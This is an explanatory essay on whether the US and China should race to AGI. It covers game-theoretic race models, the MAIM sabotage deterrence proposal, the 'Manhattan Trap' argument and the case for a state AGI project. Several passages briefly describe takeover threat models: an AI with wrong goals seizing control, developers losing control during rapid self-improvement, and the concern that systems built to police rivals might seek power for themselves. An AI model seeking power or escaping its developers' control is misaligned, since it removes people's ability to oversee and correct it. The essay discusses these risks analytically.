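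*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint published without peer review, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In its model, the danger depends on how careful the winner is, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it was careful. Holding back may therefore still make the world safer, because the careful country may win.

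They compare how bad a catastrophe would be with how good a safe win would be. Suppose the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Their formulas then imply that mutual restraint is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and that a country should hold back even if its rival races once it is about 8.9 times as bad. If the countries are twice as unsure, these figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then makes less difference to who wins.

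Anyone who thinks that a catastrophe could mean human extinction may find even 8.9 easy to accept. But "pause" here must mean something like very careful development, because in the first of these examples a country that pauses while an equally matched rival races still has an 18% chance of winning. A country that truly stopped could not win, and so could not make the winner more careful. Under that assumption, the model's formulas make racing the best reply to racing again. The model therefore supports slowing down unilaterally better than it supports stopping unilaterally.

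### Unequal countries and different beliefs

China's released models are some six to eight months behind those of the United States. Roussel and colleagues allow for such a lead. Suppose the leader's advantage is a third larger than the boost a country gets from racing. The leader then wins 88% of the time if both race, and 62% of the time if it is careful while the other races. Under the other conditions of the first example, the leader is better off holding back, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. For the country behind, a catastrophe must be about 16 times as bad as a safe win is good before the same is true.

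Trump cites a large American lead as a reason not to slow down, but in this model a large lead is what gives a country room to do so. Slowing down still isn't safe, because the country behind may see the leader's caution as its chance to overtake, and a 38% chance that a reckless rival wins is a serious risk. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of six to eight months into the model's units.

The stakes can also differ between countries. If one country values first place so highly that its own *G* is greater than *c*, it will accelerate whatever the other does. The other country's best reply is then to accelerate too, even if it would prefer that both slow down.

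The RAND model assumes that both governments agree on the size of *c*. If one thinks it is 8 and the other thinks it is 20, the first accelerates whatever the second does, and the second follows if it knows this. So one sceptical government is enough to start a race, and Trump has compared the fear of AI to a hoax.

A government that takes the danger seriously may still race because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Tan calls this incentive a "saviour premium" and calculates it by multiplying the loss from a catastrophe by the difference in trust. If a government thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, a catastrophe with a loss of 500 adds 50 to the value of going first. The premium grows with the expected harm, so the most worried government may race the hardest. Both governments can believe that their own AGI would be safer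 than the other's, though at most one of them can be right.

### Do advocates of racing understate the cost?

The cost of racing, *c*, determines which game the countries are playing, so much of the debate over racing is about how high that cost is. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that advocates of racing underestimate it. They define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others do, which goes beyond letting companies proceed. For much of their argument, they grant that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

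Some writers list five ways in which AGI could lead to catastrophe. An AI with the wrong goals might take control. The people who control a well-behaved AI might misuse it. A state that expects to lose the race might start a war to prevent defeat. Rapid disruptions might pile up until society breaks down. People might hand over power to AI systems bit by bit, because competition rewards those who do. Technical research on making AI do what its users intend would remove only the first danger. The rest need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. A race also encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

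Advocates of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models to study, so slower AI progress would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that each generation of AI is useful to safety researchers only until the next one replaces it. If a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to work with each generation. Much of their work is testing models for danger, and a test is of little use if pressure from the race keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails.

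This is a good answer about the pace of research, but it leaves open how much *c* should rise. For a rough estimate, suppose that racing adds a 15% chance of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues chose based on surveys of AI researchers. With *G* at 12, the countries escape the prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe would lower each one's payoff by more than 80, which is only a third more than the 60-point gap between first and second place. If racing adds a 1% chance, the loss has to exceed 1,200, or twenty times the gap. Racing is therefore much easier to defend on the grounds that betrayal is always the better choice if one accepts the 1% figure.

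Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers matters. They start from a prisoner's dilemma:

| Outcome for a country | Start | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

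The third column lowers the value of racing alone because rivals can steal models or sabotage projects, so a lead may not bring dominance. Racing is then no longer a strictly dominant strategy, but it still does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. A cautious government would therefore still race. The last column changes its choice by assuming that cooperation brings large benefits of its own. The case against racing thus depends heavily on whether cooperation is possible.

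Losing to a racing rival is also the worst outcome throughout. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but set the point aside. If a race between two countries is worse than losing, restraint becomes the best choice in every case.

They take no position on whether a government should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no government can be certain of this, because its own choice affects the rival's. A country that starts racing gives the other a reason to do the same, and so may create the race it feared. This is a fair criticism of models in which countries choose in secret and only once. The criticism matters less if the rival has already decided.

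### Who chooses the speed?

The RAND model assumes that governments choose the speed of development. Abraham and colleagues write that "countries guide these choices" and leave out companies' tactics. That assumption is the model's least realistic one for a government that tolerates a private race, because such a government largely lets its companies choose the speed, and their interests differ from the country's.

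If OpenAI reaches AGI before Anthropic, Anthropic has lost the race but the United States still arrives first. Competition between the two can therefore add danger without increasing what the United States gains, except to the extent that it keeps both ahead of China. Companies also bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Suppose two companies face the stakes in the example above, with a *G* of 12, and each counts only 8 of a total loss of 20. Each will accelerate regardless of what the other does. A government that counted the full 20 would hold back if it trusted its foreign rival to do the same. If it leaves the choice to its companies, it can end up with a race that states could have avoided and that nobody at home will stop.

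More companies usually make this worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams, which could be companies or states. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. How much safety a team will give up to win depends on its "enmity" towards the others. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

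The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are fewer when it has many rivals. The two effects balance when

safety = *μ* ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Here *μ* is the spread of capability between the worst possible team and the best. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger spread raises it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains less.

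The results below use their formulas with an enmity of 1 and a spread of 2. At that spread, dropping every precaution makes up for half the distance between the worst team and the best.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

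With five teams, halving the enmity reduces the risk to between 20% and 45%. The direction of these changes is more useful than the percentages, which depend on convenient assumptions about how capability is distributed.

Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close competitor then knows that it has to cut corners. Frontier developers are close to this situation, since they release models within days of each other and anyone can compare the scores.

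The rule about numbers has one exception. Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a spread of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. But the exception requires teams to keep their capability secret, which today's companies don't do.

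It is also unclear how many teams to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious may determine the outcome. Most of these programmes probably lack the computing power to compete with the leading companies, so the number that matters is much smaller, though still larger than two.

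A government could reduce the danger at home without waiting for an international agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other options, such as inspections, a limit on the number of companies, and sharing profits so that companies lose less by coming second. These measures would do the country little harm if they mainly stopped its companies from cutting corners to beat each other, but more if they slowed all of them relative to China. Companies may welcome such rules, as the industry chiefs who supported pacing in September 2026 appeared to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would accept a limit that bound everyone, and a government can impose one on every company in its territory.

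The companies also influence what the government believes about the stakes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how they link requests for lighter regulation to rivalry with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI, which used the race with China to argue against restrictions on its use of copyrighted material. Companies that profit from speed have a motive to exaggerate the value of building AGI first and play down the harm racing could do to everyone, and the government relies on them for much of what it knows about both.

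Roussel and colleagues point out that a president faces an election every four years, so the policy that helps the ruling party keep power may not be the one that serves the country best in the long run. A president who slows AI suffers politically at once if investment falls, while the reduction in *c* may not show for years, and voters can't see a catastrophe that didn't happen. The president may therefore have more to lose from slowing down than from racing, even when the opposite is true for the country.

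## What does nuclear deterrence suggest about an AGI race?

In the models above, a country can only race or hold back. Nuclear powers had more options. They threatened and spied on each other, signed treaties, and at one point agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. Writers on AGI often appeal to this history, but they draw different lessons from it about how a government should treat its companies.

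One lesson a government might draw from nuclear history is that it should get AGI first. The Manhattan Project gave the United States the atomic bomb before any other country had it, and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a similar programme for AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". A government that accepts this lesson has no reason to slow its companies and may want to help them. But the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, and key information leaked to the Soviet Union during the project itself. The monopoly also created a temptation to strike while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed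 preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Another lesson is to keep a balance between rivals. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side can gain from a nuclear attack because the other would have enough weapons left to retaliate. A good missile shield would upset this balance because its owner could attack without fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited their defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. By the same reasoning, a government can let companies go on improving their AI products but should stop any project, including a domestic one, that a rival would see as a bid for dominance.

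The remaining lesson is to limit the weapon by treaty. A government that follows it would restrain its companies only if other countries did the same and could prove it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and because nobody could yet verify that they had given them up.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views on all of this. In it, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would matter in the way the bomb did. The bomb changed world politics, he argues, because it lets a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make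 it fairly safe from invasion. To matter in the same way, AGI would have to take that protection away, and Fearon thinks this unlikely even for a superintelligence. A country that faced a perfect missile shield could still smuggle small bombs across the border or send them into ports by underwater drone.

If he is right, the United States doesn't need its own AGI to avoid conquest by a Chinese one, and China has less reason to attack an American project. But both governments would have to believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could start a war.

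### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most developed version of the balance lesson is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each power expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, so none tries.

The scheme starts with spying, because a rival must learn that a project exists, where it runs, and whether it is heading for something destabilising, such as AI that designs its own successors without human researchers. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. To find that out, a state needs informants or access to the developers' communications. Hendrycks and colleagues think most companies' security is too weak to keep a determined state out.

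The rival can then choose from increasingly aggressive responses. It could secretly interfere with training so that the finished model performs worse than its makers expected. It could openly attack the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons. It could also bomb the building, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment, and think that bombing would probably be unnecessary.

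The threat is believable because the rival faces domination if the developer keeps control of a superintelligence, and everyone is in danger if the developer loses control. The developer would also struggle to protect itself. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the rival could interfere during construction. A government that expects to lose its project before it succeeds has little reason to start.

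A threat to sabotage a rival's AGI project is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because stopping the rival serves the saboteur's own interests, while nuclear retaliation might destroy the country that carries it out. However, the threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage is likely to work. A small chance of losing two months of training probably won't deter a president the way a small chance of losing New York may. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore asks whether a state could sabotage the same rival repeatedly, and whether slow-moving governments would develop the methods in time.

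Under MAIM, a private developer's data centres are potential military targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want the largest ones built far from cities, just as nuclear powers put their missile silos in remote places. They also want inspections, so that rivals can identify data centres that only run chatbots and leave them alone.

The arrangement is also awkward for the companies because it requires their security to be imperfect. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security must be tight enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but loose enough for rival states to see each other's progress and disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies could do much better anyway, because keeping out the most capable states could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers in most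 American AI companies.

MAIM therefore does little to justify a government letting its companies do as they please. A government can tolerate commercial AI, but it has a reason to stop a company's bid for superintelligence before a foreign power does. Hendrycks and colleagues call a hands-off policy "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy", though they also reject a state-run Manhattan Project.

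### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, so Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as a forecast that states will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. Yet American companies have said for years that they are trying to build superintelligence, and they are still building. Rivals may not see these projects as an intolerable threat yet, or may be unable to stop them. They may also share the scepticism of Lonergan (2025), whose *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

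A common criticism is that nobody knows where the red line is. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that mutual assured destruction has a clear one, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI, by contrast, improves gradually. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that states could draw the line at training a model with some advanced level of hacking skill. But developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, when it has already crossed the line. Hendrycks and colleagues would have the powers spell out in advance how their responses would escalate and make sure that each side knows the other is ready to act, but this would not settle what counts as a violation.

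Rivals may also fail to see the danger in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of superintelligence, compares MAIM with an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for an international ban on frontier AI, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Both schemes need outsiders to notice dangerous progress early enough to interrupt it, and a better algorithm may leave no trace outside a company's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI inspectors might protect trade secrets by reading a developer's code and reporting only whether it complied, though they admit this is speculative.

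Sabotage is easiest when a project depends on one enormous training run in one place. If developers learn to spread training over many sites, or to manage with fewer chips, a saboteur will have more targets to find and hit. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could help with this too. But they put a large attack on many data centres at the top of their escalation ladder, under "broader hostilities", so stopping a dispersed project by force may mean starting a war.

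Even a limited attack could escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. A government that regards sabotage as an accepted practice may use it on one that regards it as an act of war. Mueller adds that the victim of a covert attack may be unable to tell who was behind it and might blame the wrong country.

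Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this risk by improving states' cyberweapons, so that nobody needs to use missiles. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is sensible to make those threats more stable. This is a good answer to anyone who expects calm without MAIM, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation.

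It is less clear how the standoff ends. This kind of deterrence is probably temporary, because as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous project will need less hardware and become harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that it shouldn't last for decades and want states to use the time to build up inspection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that, in the meantime, each side would want AI systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals, and that building them this way might encourage the systems to seek power for themselves.

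### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman reject the lesson that a country should be first. They grant its two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival above everything else. But they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to end badly.

Nuclear deterrence suggests that an AGI race might end in war. If American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, a rational Chinese government might attack the project before it was finished, gambling that a limited strike wouldn't lead to a nuclear exchange. The United States would be safe from attack if China didn't realise what was happening, but then China wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but data centres of that size are hard to hide.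 China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if its spies can't steal the project's results. If they can, China keeps up and the United States gains little.

A race that avoids war may still end in loss of control over the AI. For one state to gain a decisive advantage, its AI probably has to improve so fast that rivals can neither catch up nor intervene. Such rapid improvement would also leave developers the least time to check whether their controls still work. If those controls failed, the result would be as bad as possible, because a system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their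 fellow citizens.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show that a rational state might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision.

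Such an agreement wouldn't need to guarantee compliance. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. But Katzke and Futerman assume that winning the race is worth little, and a government that expected to win safely would value it more.

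### Does the trap catch private companies?

Katzke and Futerman have in mind a state project that is separate from ordinary commercial AI. But the current race is between companies that sell their models to the public, which changes parts of the argument.

The danger of war is probably lower while companies compete for customers, because rivals can use and imitate a model that is on sale. But a foreign government may not care who owns the data centre. According to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. They would have better grounds now that the Pentagon has awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also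 called on democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". If a company stopped selling its best model and kept it for its own research or for the armed forces, the project would look to the Chinese government much like a Manhattan Project.

Private ownership does not protect against loss of control either, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that competition between companies may make loss of control more likely.

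The weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's argument is their proposed solution, a treaty. They think it could work because inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and because the economy wouldn't yet depend on superintelligence. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. But a company can use the same staff, the same kinds of chips and even the same model for its research and its products, so inspectors would have to look deep inside the business. For this reason, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose instead an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. Companies might join to avoid being shut out of valuable markets. The cartel wouldn't slow the race by itself, but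 it would make the military part easier to monitor.

### Would a faster race be more stable?

Sarah Kreps argues that moving quickly could make the world safer, because uncertainty about rivals drives the security dilemma. She thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone knows that powerful AI is coming but nobody knows how close anyone is. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal miscalculation.

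She also expects AGI itself to help, because a government could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade. If the rival's system made similar forecasts, the two sides would be less likely to misread each other. Each country could keep control of its own system but agree on common ways to test it and report the results.

A government that tolerates a private race might welcome this argument, but the argument depends on rivals being able to observe each other's progress, for example through published test results or signs of how much computing power a project uses. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opened up alone might lose out to one that stayed secret. Her argument therefore supports a transparent race. A fast, secret race would make the dangerous period shorter but riskier. Commercial competition provides some transparency because companies publish test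 scores to attract customers, but they have less reason to do so for a model they don't intend to sell.

Her historical example doesn't fit well either. She blames uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, but these all happened when the bomb already existed. Miles Brundage notes that the Cold War balance took a long time and heavy investment in diplomacy and military talks to develop, and that the superpowers set up a hotline only after the Cuban crisis frightened them. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, leaving no time to learn this way.

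Brundage sees speed itself as the danger. Companies sometimes used to wait many months before releasing a model, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Armed forces under similar pressure might automate so much that a "flash war" broke out between their systems before any human could intervene, much as automated trading contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Brundage wants governments to agree on minimum standards, verify that developers meet them, and reward those who do. Governments would have to restrain their companies to do this, but not stop them.

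The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short, and there is little to gain by shortening it. His argument also has better evidence, because companies are already cutting corners, while nobody has built the stabilising simulations she describes.

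### How could a leading state reassure its rivals?

A country that is ahead could try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might promise never to use an AI lead to destroy another state's independence, which they call "trampling". Such a promise would be hard to make credible, because a government with overwhelming power would have little to fear from breaking it, and its leaders might be replaced or change their minds.

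Many of the usual signals fail for this reason. Spending money to show goodwill proves nothing, because a state that secretly planned to dominate everyone would do the same to avoid an attack in the meantime. A public promise works only if the damage to the state's reputation from breaking it would outweigh the gains from domination, but voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary.

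The United States could make a stronger promise by putting something valuable at risk. For example, it could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing it would lose them if it attacked a rival. But it might seize the chips back, or decide that domination was worth losing them. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that would shut down American military data centres after an American first strike. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

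Their more practical suggestions are modest. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert action, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. These steps would not reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to violate its sovereignty, but a real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it. Because a preventive war would be so destructive, a little reassurance on each point might be enough to avert it.

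Most of these measures bind the government and leave its companies free to race. But a rival would still want proof that no American company was secretly training a more dangerous model, which would mean inspecting private data centres. A promise not to dominate other countries would not reassure a rival that fears an accident. Trump's public statement that "Whoever wins AI, wins" also does little to reassure other countries about what would happen if they lost.

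### Where the nuclear analogy fails

A government that gives up nuclear weapons gives up very little else, but one that stops frontier AI also gives up new products and perhaps new medicines. Nuclear power has civilian uses too, but inspectors can judge how close a country is to a bomb by measuring how far it has enriched its uranium, and they have no comparable measure for an AI model.

States own nuclear arsenals, so the leaders who negotiate over them also control them. In an AGI race, a government has to make promises on behalf of companies with their own schedules and interests. Kreps warns that a company's misstep could set off an escalation that no government chose.

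Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Anyone who wants a second bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but a trained model is a file, and once someone publishes it nobody can take it back. A raid on a data centre may therefore destroy the building but leave copies of the model intact elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare uranium to AI chips, which governments can also track because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. This analogy works better, but Brundage cautions that knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are used for.

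Finally, AGI may have no equivalent of a nuclear test. When the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive debris within days, and the US government knew its monopoly was over. If nobody can identify the threshold for AGI, a government trying to be first might not know when it could safely slow down, and its rivals might not know when to carry out their threats.

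## Why leave AGI to private companies rather than a state project?

A government that fears a rival's AGI could try to build its own, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. One reason not to is the sovereignty argument's third premise, that private companies are the fastest route to AGI. But if a state project would be faster or much safer, fear of a rival would be a reason to take the work away from companies.

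### What companies and governments spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion. The total is the latest figure in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's tally of the companies' own forecasts.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or perhaps $30–40 billion at today's prices. The adjusted figure understates the effort, because the American economy was much smaller then. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, instead apply the project's peak share of the economy, 0.4%, to the 2025 economy. They do the same for the Apollo programme.

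| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal non-defence AI research, fiscal year 2025 (Segal) | About $3.3 billion |
| Private American investment in AI, 2024 (Segal) | Over $109 billion |
| Manhattan Project, peak year, as a share of today's economy (Berg and Ho) | About $122 billion |
| Apollo, peak year, as a share of today's economy (Berg and Ho) | About $244 billion |
| Four technology companies' planned capital spending, 2026 (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion |

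The four companies therefore plan to spend about six times as much in one year as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, even after allowing for the growth of the economy. The rows measure different things, because capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses and the computers that run ordinary websites, while the federal figure covers only research. But these differences are too small to explain the gap. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

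Companies therefore have the money, but a state project might still be faster. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project with the Apollo program's share of the economy and all the country's AI chips could make the growth in computing power arrive about two years sooner. By the end of 2027, it could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. They assumed a budget of up to $244 billion a year. The four companies have since spent far more than that, so public money would now add less.

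Even so, Berg and Ho think pooling the chips would by itself give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and save about a year, longer than the six to eight months by which China's released models trail American ones. A government could also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put the project's orders for power equipment ahead of everyone else's.

But an extra year's worth of chips doesn't guarantee a year's progress. Developers run smaller experiments before a large training run, and these take time no matter how many chips are available. Berg and Ho also assume that the project has ample political support. The third premise is therefore plausible, but the spending figures can't prove it.

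### The case for relying on companies

The most obvious advantage for a government is that investors pay for the work. If AGI never arrives, shareholders and lenders lose their money before taxpayers do.

Investors may not fund the companies forever, though. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over in the third quarter of 2025 after paying for their operations and investments. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that the companies are borrowing at an unprecedented rate and that Google's owner lost almost $500 billion in market value in a day. If investors stop funding the American effort, it will slow without any government decision, and the government would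 then have to choose between paying for it and accepting the slower pace.

Companies also earn revenue from AI, which helps sustain the work. Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% in a year, and Microsoft's rose 48%. A state project would instead depend on Congress to renew its budget. NASA's budget was already falling when the first astronauts reached the Moon in 1969.

The people who know how to build frontier models already work for companies, and a state project would have to persuade them to move. Many would earn less and have to work in secret. Security vetting might exclude foreigners, including the many Chinese researchers now at American companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that even in China, where the state has more power over companies, a nationalised developer could fall behind if its best researchers left. The risk is probably greater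 in the United States, where researchers can easily join another company or start their own.

Another advantage of private companies is that people with unpopular ideas can look for another investor when the first one refuses, while in a state project they might have nowhere else to go if one committee turns them down. If several companies try different methods, one company's mistake also doesn't hold back the others, though a state project can try several methods too. The Manhattan Project built plants for different ways of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium, because nobody knew which would work in time.

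An openly declared state project might also alarm rivals more than a commercial one and put off friendly countries. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with the companies, foreign partners may stop trusting American AI. The Cairo Review makes a similar point about the brief ban on Anthropic's Fable 5. Foreign customers who fear that Washington could cut off their access have a reason to choose Chinese models they can download and keep.

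Most of these arguments support private funding and staffing more than private control. Private companies build American fighter jets, but the government decides what the jets must do and which countries may buy them. A government could likewise let investors pay for AGI and still set conditions on how companies develop it.

### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a state project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He found it insane that the government might let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

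Aschenbrenner thinks that the risk of theft alone justifies a state project. A spy who copied a trained model could hand China the result of the whole effort, and he doubts that any company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Protection would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and guards at the data centres. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported that he also expected American developers to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because successful espionage can go undetected. A state project that sold no access to its models would at least stop Chinese companies from distilling them.

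State control doesn't guarantee secrecy, as the Manhattan Project's leaks to the Soviet Union showed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project would rely on the same supply chains as private companies. Components might contain hidden Chinese devices for surveillance or sabotage, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. Moving production to the United States would take years.

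Aschenbrenner's next reason is that one decision-maker could handle safety better than several competing companies. Suppose tests of a new system give worrying but unclear results, and researchers want to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. A company might not see those reports, and if it waited, an American competitor could overtake it. A merged project could use part of the country's lead for safety work without that fear. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams usually take fewer risks when there are fewer of them, which supports his argument. But if a single decision-maker gets it wrong, no other American developer can do better, and Aschenbrenner himself isn't confident that a government would do the job well.

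Merging the companies into a state project would end the race between them. It would also remove commercial pressure, because the project would have no products to launch or shareholders to satisfy. But the project would still be racing China, and Aschenbrenner's job description for its leader begins with the instruction to build AGI "and to build it fast".

Finally, he argues that a democracy should put its most powerful weapons under public authority. The constitution, the courts and a shared commitment to democracy have restrained the government for centuries, he says, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He seems to mean OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. His argument is strong if superintelligence would be comparable to a nuclear arsenal, but weaker for a system that does the work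 of a good engineer.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* develops this objection. It suggests that AGI may be more like electricity, which thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and knowledge. The armed forces could then keep their own uses secret and leave the rest of the industry alone. A government would want to lock everyone else out if AGI were instead a single machine that could do anything on command.

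### What happened to Aschenbrenner's prediction?

Aschenbrenner presented the project mainly as a forecast, predicting that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

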